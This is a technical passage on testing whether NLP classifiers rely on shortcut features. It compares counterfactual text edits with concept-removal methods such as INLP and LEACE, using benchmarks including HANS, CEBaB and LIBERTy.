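| Accuracy before removal | 100% | 100% |
| Edit effect on the probability of entailment | 0 | +0.10 |
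| Accuracy after removal | 50% | 50% |
| Removal effect on the probability of entailment | 0 | +0.05 |

Accuracy after removal can't distinguish the models. The average change in probability can, but only because both answers are equally common among the negated hypotheses. If 70% of them were not entailed, the sound model's removal effect would be +0.18, more than three times the shortcut's effect in balanced data.

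This example also shows that the definition of reliance is ambiguous. It requires changing the feature "with everything else the same", which could mean the same wording or the same meaning. The sound model's output changes, as it should, if we insert "not" and leave the other words alone, but it doesn't change if we keep the meaning the same. Testing for a shortcut requires the edit that keeps the meaning, whereas removal detects any use of negation, including correct use.

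*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes this difference in terms of necessity and sufficiency. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that a text's label would change if the feature had a different value. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with another label would produce the label in question. Both probabilities are low for a director's name in a film review, so the name is irrelevant to the sentiment. The word "not" is necessary in many inference pairs but not sufficient.

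To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in a sample of 20 examples and then labelled the results themselves. The estimated probability of necessity was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. The sample is small, and the figures depend on the replacements. Changing "The actor paid the doctor" to "The teacher paid the doctor" changes the label, but changing it to "An actor paid the doctor" doesn't. Joshi and colleagues conclude that we can't test whether a model is robust by changing a necessary feature, because the model's prediction ought to change. That is true if we replace "not" with a random word, but not if we reword the sentence to keep the answer the same.

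One recommended test keeps the feature and changes the words around it, but this also gives inconsistent results. On pairs with high word overlap and no entailment, RoBERTa-large got 56.2% right in HANS and 93.6% right in MNLI's development set. BERT got 12.9% right in HANS and 82.5% in MNLI. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive, so some of its difficulty comes from grammar rather than word overlap.

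Their removal experiment fits the idea that deleting a necessary feature hurts a model even when the feature is not a shortcut. They trained RoBERTa-large on versions of MNLI in which the feature and the label were independent, then used INLP to remove the feature. The feature was either word overlap or an irrelevant "!!" added to some hypotheses. After about 300 rounds, a probe could no longer predict overlap well, and accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap had dropped sharply. Removing the punctuation had little effect on accuracy. In a further test on negation, accuracy held up for longer and then fell suddenly.

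The balanced data make correlation a less likely explanation for these losses than in most INLP studies. But hundreds of rounds can destroy a lot of other information, and Joshi and colleagues don't report a random-direction control. They also trained a new task classifier on the altered hidden states each time. The results therefore show that the states no longer contained what the task requires, but they don't directly show what the original classifier used.

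A synthetic task in the same study has the same structure as the n·p example. Each input is a list of ten symbols, and the label depends on whether the first two match, but is reversed if the symbol 2 appears anywhere in the list. In small networks trained on this task, the presence of the symbol 2 remained easy to read from the hidden states even when it was statistically independent of the label. When the symbol had no role in the task, its presence became harder to read as its correlation with the label weakened. So a sound model can give positive results on both a probe and a removal test for a feature that matters in combination with others.

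The result also depends on which layer is tested. Removing n before the model combines it with p reduces the model's accuracy to chance. Removing n after the product has been computed has no effect if later layers use only the product. A researcher who tested a single layer could therefore report that the model depends completely on negation, or that it doesn't depend on it at all.

### A feature that few texts contain

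Sometimes the tests agree about every text and differ only in the average. Suppose a feature occurs in 5% of texts and raises the probability of a label by 0.4, in a model where effects add up. Editing the feature out of the texts that have it lowers the probability by 0.4.

Now code the feature as 1 when present and 0 when absent, so that its mean is 0.05. Removal to the mean changes the texts with the feature by 0.4 × (0.05 − 1) = −0.38 and the others by 0.4 × 0.05 = +0.02. The signed average over all texts is

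0.05 × (−0.38) + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0

Averaging the absolute values gives 0.05 × 0.38 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.038. In general, for a feature with frequency q and effect b, the signed average is zero and the absolute average is 2q(1 − q)b. A researcher who reported either number could easily conclude that the model doesn't use the feature.

The result also depends on the value that removal leaves behind, more than it would for a common feature:

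| Value left by removal | Change in texts with the feature | Change in other texts | Signed average | Absolute average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (0.05) | −0.38 | +0.02 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Zero, the value for texts without the feature | −0.40 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Midpoint between the groups (0.5) | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.18 | 0.20 |

With the midpoint, the average effect has the wrong sign and comes almost entirely from texts that never contained the feature. Reporting the effect only for texts that have the feature solves most of this problem. Removal to the mean then gives −0.38, almost the same as the edit. Ravuru and Srivastava already measure edit effects only on such texts, because GPT-4o can only remove a pattern from a text that contains it.

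Averages have hidden large differences in removal studies. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from BERT's hidden states and had it predict masked words, overall accuracy fell from 57.0% to 33.3%. Accuracy fell only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns, but from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions. If only conjunctions had been affected, overall accuracy would have fallen very little.

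### A feature with more than one route to the output

A text edit changes every route from the feature to the output, while removal may block only some of them. Suppose negation adds 2 to the log-odds of contradiction, with 0.5 coming from information already in the summary vector at layer 6 and 1.5 from a later layer that reads the token "not" directly. If the total log-odds are 3, the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.95.

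| Change | Log-odds | Probability | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.95 | |
| Edit the text | 1.0 | 0.73 | −0.22 |
| Remove negation from the summary vector at layer 6 | 2.5 | 0.92 | −0.03 |

Both results are correct, but removal measures only the smaller of the two routes. Removal can also show a larger effect than the edit. If the later layer contributed −0.5 instead of 1.5, the two routes would cancel out and the edit would have no effect, but removing the feature from the summary vector would still lower the log-odds by 0.5.

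Altering every token's hidden state at one layer blocks all the direct routes, since the next layer has no other input, but studies don't always do this. When Elazar and colleagues removed properties from BERT's earlier layers, they did not alter its special tokens, including the one that classifiers use as a summary of the text. Later layers could still use any information already in those tokens' hidden states.

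Even when information about the feature can't bypass the removal, later layers may recompute the feature from other information. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT's later layers recovered most of the part-of-speech information when the word was visible. When the word was masked, probes on the later layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy after removal from the second layer, compared with 31.8% for guessing. A likely reason for the difference is that a visible word's identity reveals its part of speech, and the removal doesn't delete that identity.

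### When later layers compensate

Removal can also change what later layers do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens) with its output from a different prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the model's original answer, and later layers that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the score that answer had lost.

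McGrath and colleagues use a small formula to show how the two tests can disagree. The input is u, a component passes on a copy x = u, and the output is y = x + f(x, u). The backup function f is 0 if x equals u, and u otherwise. With u = 1, the output is 1. Editing the input to u = 0 also changes x to 0, so y = 0 and the edit effect is −1. If we instead keep u = 1 and set x to 0, f returns 1, so the output stays at 1 and the removal effect is 0.

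Backups like this exist in at least one well-studied case. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small favours "Mary" over "John" by a margin of 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that disabling the three attention heads (parts of an attention layer) mainly responsible for this choice changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Disabling both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as disabling each head separately and adding up the effects.

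Compensation is less consistent across ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual heads in several model families and found that later components usually made up for part of the loss, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. They measured compensation for each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest, because on most tokens a head has little effect to compensate for.

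They attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to normalisation, the step that rescales a hidden state before the model uses it. Suppose the state is (3, 4), where the first number is the part we remove and the second is other evidence for the answer. The state has length 5, so normalisation gives (0.6, 0.8), and the total support for the answer is 1.4. If the scale stayed the same, removing the first number would leave 0.8. But removal changes the state to (0, 4), which has length 4, so normalisation gives (0, 1) and the support is 1.0. Rescaling makes up a third of the expected loss without any layer holding a backup copy. A single feature usually accounts for a much smaller part of a real hidden state, so this effect should be smaller in most removal tests.

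Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that later components react to damage. In four language models, they identified one or two neurons that carried more than half of the true-or-false judgement, set them to different levels, and measured how much other units contributed. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the level, and 52 of these opposed the original neurons even in the unaltered model. Disabling the neurons reduces this opposition, which looks like later units repairing the damage.

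An opposing unit that always cancels a fixed share of a neuron's contribution does not make the two tests disagree, because it shrinks both effects by the same proportion. If the neuron contributes λ to the score and the opposing unit contributes −0.4λ, the total is 0.6λ. Switching λ from 1 to −1 changes the total by 1.2, and removing the feature (setting λ to 0) changes it by 0.6. Removal has half the effect of switching, as it would without the opposing unit. The tests can disagree when a backup switches on only if the signal is missing, because the backup can hide the effect of removal and leave the effect of the edit intact.

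Ahmad and colleagues have good evidence for the opposing units in their own setting. Straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at other doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. But they tested one task at one token and fitted the lines to averages over hundreds of pairs, so the results don't rule out the irregular behaviour that Rushing and Nanda saw on individual tokens. These studies also disabled neurons, heads or whole layers, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether models compensate for a missing feature in the same way. Compensation is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation when removing a feature has no effect.

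### Editing the text after removal

We can find out whether the removal blocked the feature's influence by combining the tests. Apply r while the model processes both the original text x and the edited text x′, and calculate

edit effect after removal = mean of f_r(x′) − f_r(x)

If the edit effect was clear before removal and is close to zero afterwards, the edit worked through the information that r deletes. If the effect hasn't changed, the edit works through something r doesn't delete. Gong and colleagues use the same design to find backup heads, measuring a head's effect with the main heads working and again with them disabled.

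In the earlier bamboo-stick example, the edit effect was −0.25, and the original text had a probability of 0.88 after removal. If the edited text has a probability of 0.69 after removal, the edit effect is then 0.69 − 0.88 = −0.19, so the removal blocks only about a quarter of the original effect. Log-odds are a better scale for this comparison when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, because the same change in log-odds produces a smaller change in probability there.

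The combined test separates several explanations that we can't tell apart from the removal effect alone. For the rare feature, the edit effect falls from 0.4 to zero after removal, which shows that the removal worked and the average hid its effect. In the backup formula, the edit effect is still −1 after x is set to 0, because the backup passes on the value of u. We can't tell from the test whether the feature took another route or a backup replaced it, but in both cases the removal failed to block the feature's effect.

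It can also reveal a removal that mixes the feature with task information. In the earlier example of a slanted probe, the edit has no effect on the model's score before the projection but changes it by almost 2 afterwards. Kumar and colleagues saw something similar when they changed sentence length after several rounds of INLP.

An edit may stop changing the model's output after the feature is removed only because the removal damaged the model so badly that it no longer responds to any edit. To check for this, the researcher should make an edit that ought to matter for other reasons, such as replacing "asleep" with "running", and confirm that the altered model still responds normally. The researcher should also compare the result with the effect of removing random directions in the same way. If the original edit changed the wording as well as the feature, some of its effect should remain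 even after a perfect removal.

### What each combination of results could mean

The table gives the main explanations for each pair of results. "Yes" means a statistically clear effect before any of the further checks.

| Edit effect | Removal effect | Possible explanations | What to measure next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model relies on the feature. Or both tests are wrong: the edit changed the label or wording, and the removal deleted task information. | Compare the edit with a benign-edit baseline and check its labels. Apply the removal to a clean classifier. If both effects hold up, repeat the edit after removal to see whether they involve the same information. |
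| Yes | No | The feature takes another route, or later layers restore it. The feature is rare and the average hides the effect. The removal was incomplete. Or the edit changed something else. | Use a benign-edit baseline to check for an effect of wording, then repeat the edit after removal. If its effect has gone, look at texts with the feature separately. If it remains, remove the feature from every token and at several layers. |
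| No | Yes | The model uses the feature correctly in combination with others. Several routes cancel out. The removal deleted task information. Or there were too few edited pairs to detect an effect. | Apply the removal to a clean classifier; a similar effect there suggests damage. Repeat the edit after removal; a new effect suggests a slanted removal. To check for correct use, insert "not" before and after removal. Removal at several layers and tokens can reveal routes with opposite effects. |
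| No | No | The model doesn't rely on the feature. Or the edits were too few or too weak, and the removal was incomplete or tested the wrong layer. | Edit more texts and remove the feature at several layers. Run both tests on a model deliberately trained to use the feature, to check that they can detect it. |

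## How well removal predicts the effect of a real edit

Several of the checks above need edited texts, which are expensive to write. If the removal effect reliably predicted the edit effect, researchers could skip the editing. To test whether it does, they must compare each prediction with the model's output on a text that someone has already edited.

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) is such a collection, made from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowd workers made the opinion of one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive or negative, or removed it, and tried to leave everything else unchanged. With the edits, the collection has 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the opinions in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

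None of the four aspects is a spurious feature, because each is a proper reason for a higher or lower rating. Changing the food from bad to good raised the workers' ratings by 1.84 stars on average and BERT's predicted rating by 1.90, so BERT's large response was appropriate. The benchmark therefore tests how well a method estimates an effect, not whether it detects shortcuts. A shortcut such as a negation word may be easier to remove cleanly than an opinion about food. But if removal can't predict the effect of an edit here, researchers need some other reason to trust it for shortcuts.

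### Measuring the error for each text

The benchmark scores predictions for individual reviews. Let N(x) be the list of probabilities that the model gives to the five ratings. The individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE, of changing review x into x′ is

ICaCE = N(x′) − N(x)

This is the edit effect for one text before any averaging, with a separate number for each rating. (Strictly, the formula estimates the ICaCE from a single edited review. The full definition averages over all the reviews that the same diner might have written if only that aspect of the meal had been different.)

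An explanation method estimates this list from the original review alone. Its ICaCE error is the average distance between its estimates and the real effects. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Cosine distance compares only the direction of the two lists, norm difference compares only their magnitude, and L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which depends on both.

For example, suppose a model with three possible ratings gives a review the probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), and the edited review gets (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The real effect is (0.5, 0.1, −0.6). Two invented estimates show how the distances differ:

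| Estimate | Cosine distance | Norm difference | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.05, −0.30) | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| (0.10, 0.50, −0.60) | 0.26 | 0 | 0.57 |

The first estimate has the right direction but is half the right size. The second is the right size but moves too much probability to the middle rating.

### Turning removal into a prediction

For INLP, Abraham and colleagues used the effect of removal on each review as their estimate of the edit's effect. They ran ten rounds for each aspect, although probe accuracy had already fallen to chance after four or five.

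They also tested CausaLM, an earlier method that trains a new language model by adversarial removal, while a second training task preserves information about the aspect most correlated with the one being removed. If φ is the original language model, φ′ the new one, and N and N′ are classifiers trained on their hidden states, the estimate is

CausaLM estimate = N′(φ′(x)) − N(φ(x))

The second training task is meant to address correlation, which INLP doesn't. But the estimate comes from comparing two separately trained models, so it also includes any other differences training produced between them.

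Both methods can only estimate the effect of making an opinion unknown. If a review praises the food, they give the same estimate whether the edit turns the praise into criticism or removes it. About 39% of the edit pairs in the whole collection switch an opinion between positive and negative. As with the neurons described earlier, deleting a value has a smaller effect than reversing it. Changing the opinion of the food from negative to positive raised BERT's rating by 1.90 stars, and changing it from negative to unknown raised the rating by 1.00.

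The baseline is much simpler. To predict how the model's output would change if a review described the food as bad, it finds a different review with bad food and the same opinions on service, ambiance and noise, runs the model on that review, and subtracts the output for the original. A classifier labels the opinions. The two reviews may come from different restaurants and share almost no sentences.

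These are the errors for BERT, where lower is better. The random method subtracts one random list of probabilities from another, and S-Learner predicts the model's output from the four opinion labels alone.

| Method | Cosine distance | Norm difference | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Different review with the right labels | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
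| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Of the six methods tested, only INLP and S-Learner matched or beat the baseline on any measure. INLP predicted the direction of the effect about as well as the baseline, but it was worse than random at predicting the size. Its norm difference and L2 distance were close together, so its estimates were probably much too small. A method that always predicted no change would get the same score on both measures, since each would equal the size of the real effect.

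The comparison is a little unfair to removal, because the baseline uses the new value of the aspect and INLP doesn't. A fairer test would use only the edits that delete an opinion. Still, INLP's good result for direction on BERT didn't hold for every model. On GPT-2, its cosine distance was 1.00, the same as random, while the baseline's was 0.59.

### Learning from edited examples

None of these methods was trained on edited reviews. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) used the edits in CEBaB's training set to train a second model, the proxy, to predict how the original model responds to edits. The proxy starts as a copy of the original model. It is trained to produce the original model's output when given an ordinary review. When the review comes with a signal such as "food becomes negative", it is trained to produce the original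 model's output on the edited review.

In one version the signal is an extra token at the end of the review. In the other it is a change to a hidden state, which makes this version closer to a removal test:

1. Reserve part of a hidden state for each aspect. For BERT, each part has 192 numbers from one token in the tenth layer.
2. Run the proxy on some other review in which the food is bad, and copy the numbers in the part reserved for food.
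3. Run the proxy on the original review, and replace its numbers for food with the copied ones.
4. Train the proxy so that its output matches the original model's output on the edited review.

The proxy gets information about the new opinion only from the copied numbers, so training pushes it to store opinions about food in the place those numbers occupy. Because the method sets a new value instead of deleting the old one, it can handle every kind of edit in the collection.

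With BERT, the hidden-state version had an L2 error of 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method, and a cosine distance of 0.36, compared with 0.59. The token version did about equally well. When Wu and colleagues trained the token version on different reviews with the right labels instead of human edits, its L2 error rose from 0.45 to 0.63, which means much of the improvement depended on real edits.

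This is good evidence that a change to a hidden state can predict the effect of a text edit. But it comes from a proxy trained for this purpose, and the original model may store opinions about food somewhere else or spread them over many places. Using the proxy in place of the original model would avoid this problem, and Wu and colleagues found that the proxies rated reviews about as accurately as the models they copied. Training also used 19,684 pairs of texts. A researcher with that many edits of a suspected shortcut could measure the edit effect directly, and would need a proxy only to make predictions for new texts.

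A language model can also write the edit. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3 examples of human edits, asked it to edit new reviews, and ran the original model on the edited reviews. When the original model was GPT-2, the L2 error was 0.43, compared with 0.41 for the hidden-state proxy and 0.60 for the best earlier method. When it was an older recurrent network, GPT-3's edits had a lower error than the hidden-state proxy (0.49 versus 0.54). In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) likewise found that language-model edits predicted effects on CEBaB better than matching, which looks for similar existing texts with the new feature value. Matching worked better with several texts than with one.

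### Are human edits the right reference?

All these scores assume that the human edit changes only the chosen aspect, but some edits clearly change more. In one pair, a worker was asked to add a complaint about noise to "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant" and changed the ending to "an extremely loud restaurant", which also deleted the remark about hotels. The workers' rating fell from three stars to one, and we can't tell how much of the fall is due to each change.

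Abraham and colleagues checked for this variation in 176 cases where a review had two edits with the same goal. The majority ratings of the two edited reviews usually differed by no more than one star, which they consider a minor problem. But one star is about the average effect of deleting a complaint about service or ambiance, so a difference of that size could matter a lot for a measure that scores each review separately, and even a perfect method would have some error on this benchmark.

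Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, raise a more basic objection to benchmarks of human edits. People and language models edit text in much the same way, changing a few words and leaving the rest. Such a benchmark may therefore reward a method for imitating human editors, even if their edits poorly reflect how the text would have differed if the feature had been different.

Their alternative, published in January 2026, is to generate both texts from an explicit causal model, a set of equations for how each concept depends on the others. They wrote three such models, for interviews with nurses about workplace violence, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. In the nurse data, for example, age A and years of experience T each have three levels, coded 0, 1 and 2, and T follows from A by

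T = min(2, max(0, round(0.8A + ε)))

where ε is random noise. A young nurse with A = 0 and ε = 0.3 has T = round(0.3) = 0. To find out what would have happened if she were in the oldest group, the program keeps ε at 0.3, sets A to 2 and recalculates T = round(1.9) = 2. It does the same for every other concept that depends on age.

GPT-4o then writes one text from the original values and another from the new ones. For both, it receives the same template, based on real documents or on a structured interview, and the same made-up personal details. Toker and colleagues set its temperature to zero so that random word choices don't add further differences. The three datasets each have between 932 and 1,317 pairs, and the texts are a little over 300 words long.

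This defines the pairs exactly, but the definition isn't always suitable for testing for shortcuts. When the nurse's age changes, her experience changes too, so the reference effect of "age" includes the effect of experience. We can use it to learn how the model would treat an older nurse, but not whether the model relies on age itself.

GPT-4o's texts also don't always express the intended concept values. Human annotators found that the texts expressed 94.2% of these values on average, but only 84.7% for the job applications. One pair was supposed to differ in whether the applicant had done volunteer work. The original already described volunteering at a care facility, and GPT-4o reworded most of the statement in the second version. A benign-edit baseline would show how much of the reference effects comes from such rewording.

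### What changed with the new reference

Removal did badly again. Toker and colleagues tested LEACE only on the symptom data, because a symptom can be absent, whereas it isn't clear what deleting a nurse's age would mean. They also needed access to hidden states, so they could test only three models, which they had trained to name the disease. The table averages the results for those three models on that dataset. The error is the mean of the three CEBaB distances. The order score is how often a method correctly predicts which of two changes would raise the probability of a disease more, and guessing would be right about half the time.

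| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a model trained on the task | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Matching by general similarity of the texts | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Matching by predicted concept labels | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Edits written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |

LEACE's result has at least two likely causes. First, LEACE moves each text's hidden state to a point between the group with the symptom and the group without it, while the reference pairs add or remove the symptom completely. Second, the symptoms are correlated because each disease causes several of them. When LEACE removes fever, it probably also removes some of the evidence for other symptoms, as it removed task evidence in the earlier two-coordinate example.

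Averaging over texts didn't clearly help. Toker and colleagues also had each method rank the seven symptoms by overall importance to the model. LEACE put 12 to 14 of the 21 pairs of symptoms in the right order, depending on the model, compared with an average of 10 or 11 for a random ranking. The best matching method got 17 to 19 right.

That method searches for the three most similar texts with the new value, measuring similarity by the hidden states of a DeBERTa model trained on the same task. It had the lowest error on all three datasets, averaging 0.34 across five models. But its lead was largest when the model under study was also a DeBERTa model trained on that task, with an error of 0.16. For GPT-4o, which had no such training, the method's error was 0.48, compared with 0.53 for matching by labels.

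Edits written by a language model did worse than every kind of matching, the reverse of what Gat and colleagues had found on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues take this as support for their objection to human edits. It does give some support, but the two benchmarks also measure different things. Gemini had to predict how a change in one concept would affect the others without being given the equations, while matching had the advantage of drawing on texts from the same generator. The result is a good reason not to treat language-model edits as a perfect reference, but it gives little reason to stop using them to test one surface feature at a time.

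Toker and colleagues also used the pairs to measure how strongly each model responds to a person's race, gender and age, adding up the absolute changes in all the output probabilities. Their results only partly support their conclusion that GPT-4o has unusually low sensitivity to demographic concepts, which they say is probably due to its safety training. Its response to gender in job applications was the smallest of the five models, at 0.21, while the three models trained on the data scored between 0.36 and 0.43. But in the nurse interviews its response to race was the largest, at 0.72. Llama 3.1 had low scores for race, gender and age in those interviews, but also for department, seniority and every other concept, so its output may depend little on the text. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

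### From deletion to a counterfactual hidden state

Removal does poorly on these benchmarks partly because it deletes the feature's value, while the edit replaces that value with another. In 2024 Lemberger and Saillenfest proposed using concept removal to build a counterfactual representation, a hidden state that stands for the same text with a different value of the feature. In the simplest version, we split the hidden state into the part that removal deletes and the part it keeps, then replace the deleted part with one typical of texts that have the new value.

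In the earlier example with balanced data, LEACE changes the hidden state (m, s) = (1, 1) to (1, 0) by deleting (0, 1). For a text without the shortcut, the deleted part would be (0, −1). Adding that to (1, 0) gives (1, −1), the state that a perfect text edit would produce.

If m and s agree in 80% of the texts, the error in the removal carries over to the method, because LEACE deletes part of m along with s. It keeps (0.4, 0) and deletes (0.6, 1). The deleted part for a text without the shortcut is (−0.6, −1), and adding this to (0.4, 0) gives (−0.2, −1). The score of the model that uses only m falls from 2 to −0.4, although a real edit wouldn't change it. This false effect is twice as large as the one from deletion alone, as it was with the slanted direction earlier.

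Such an error is hard to see in a list of several hundred numbers, but a researcher can turn the altered hidden state back into text. To do this, the researcher trains a separate model to reconstruct texts from their hidden states and gives it the altered state. The researcher can then read the new text to see what else changed, and run the original classifier on it, as in an ordinary edit test.

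Suppose we reverse gender in the hidden state for a male surgeon's biography, and the reconstructed text describes a female nurse. The edit should have changed the pronouns but not the occupation. If most nurses in the data are women, the direction learned for gender may contain some information about nursing, so any change in a classifier's output could be a response to the new occupation.

The reconstruction can introduce errors too. The model that writes the text may have learned that biographies of women often describe nurses, so it may write "nurse" even though the altered state still encodes that the person is a surgeon. Reconstructing the unaltered state as well shows which mistakes occur without any intervention. A validation probe for occupation, like those described earlier, can then help show whether the occupation changed in the hidden state or only in the text.

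## Word overlap and negation in natural language inference

The judge-and-actor example comes from HANS, a test set of sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs, so a model that predicts entailment whenever the words overlap gets the other half wrong.

### How HANS works

McCoy and colleagues designed HANS around three rules that a model might pick up from MNLI.

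| Rule | What the model assumes | A premise and hypothesis on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" |

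The rules are nested, since a clause is an unbroken stretch of words and any such stretch uses only words from the premise. To test each rule separately, the pairs for a broader rule never fit a narrower one. Each rule has ten sentence templates, and it gives the right answer on five of them and the wrong answer on the rest. A program filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words, producing 30,000 pairs.

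Templates can also block some other shortcuts. A model could reject "The book read the student" just because books don't read, so HANS uses nouns and verbs that still make sense when the nouns are swapped. If a pair depends on an unusual use of a verb, MNLI's training set contains the verb used that way at least 50 times. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment.

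BERT, after training on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. Its accuracy on HANS was very uneven:

| Rule tested | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50% in every cell. BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, as a model following the rules would. If the sentences were simply confusing, we would expect mistakes in both directions, and people did make both kinds. Crowd workers were 76% accurate on HANS, with similar accuracy on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

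BERT didn't always follow the overlap rule. It got 39% right on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% on pairs that only swapped the subject and object. McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT lacked the grammatical knowledge to handle these swaps, because the same pretrained model does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require finding the subject. They think training on MNLI did too little to make BERT use that knowledge.

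To test this, they added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, about 8% of the size of MNLI. BERT then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy did not drop. But when they left some templates out of the added data, the results were mixed. BERT had originally answered all the entailed passives correctly, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors". After training on added data that included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, it got 0% of them right. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment. Counterfactually augmented data can also teach a new shortcut when editors favour one kind of change.

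### The same training, a hundred times

Results from one trained copy of BERT are a poor predictor of results from other copies. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights. They varied only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top.

On MNLI's development set, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies agreed on an average of 93.1% of the examples. They were also fairly consistent on five of the six HANS categories (three rules, each with entailed and non-entailed pairs). In the sixth, non-entailed pairs that test lexical overlap, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On the pairs in that category that swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

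This matters when comparing editing with removal. If one team edits texts for its own copy of BERT and another erases overlap from a different copy, the two copies may differ in how much they use overlap, even with the same MNLI score. However, Ravuru and Srivastava's edit test led to the same conclusions for three training runs of each model. Reliance on a feature in ordinary MNLI sentences may therefore be more stable than behaviour on the unusual sentences in HANS, though three runs are too few to be sure.

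### Low overlap has a bias of its own

HANS contains only pairs with complete overlap. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, looked at the whole range. They measured overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise, trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, and tested them on all of SNLI. These are BERT's results:

| Share of hypothesis words found in the premise | Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on non-entailed pairs |
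|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| Above 0 and under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% |

BERT is strongly biased towards predicting entailment only when the overlap is complete, meaning that every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. When the hypothesis contains one or two new words, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rises from 13.3% to 83.0%. Labelling errors could partly explain the 13.3%, because non-entailed pairs with complete overlap are very rare in SNLI and a few mislabelled entailments would make up a noticeable share of them. When overlap is low, BERT has the opposite bias and misses nearly half of the entailments. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias.

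Some low-overlap entailments must also be harder even for a model that uses no shortcut. Recognizing that "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside" requires knowing that a couple is people and that grass is usually outdoors. A table like this can't separate that difficulty from a learned tendency to answer "non-entailment" when few words match. Label-preserving edits could separate the two by rewording the hypothesis to share more words with the premise while keeping its meaning.

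Rajaee and colleagues also tried three methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. One of them, product of experts, raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 29.3% to 62.2%, but lowered its accuracy on entailed pairs from 98.5% to 71.6%. Much of the apparent improvement came from BERT answering "entailment" less often. None of the three methods helped much on pairs with little word overlap.

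The bias seems to come from training on the task. When Rajaee and colleagues gave BERT the task as a fill-in-the-blank question, without this training, it showed no preference for either label. Training on a few examples was enough to produce a preference for entailment, and balancing those examples by overlap partly prevented it.

Studies also define "overlap" differently. In HANS it means complete overlap, while two of the features in Ravuru and Srivastava's edit test were "more than two shared words" and "more than half the words shared". BERT's behaviour changes so sharply near 100% overlap that a model could rely heavily on one of these features and hardly at all on another.

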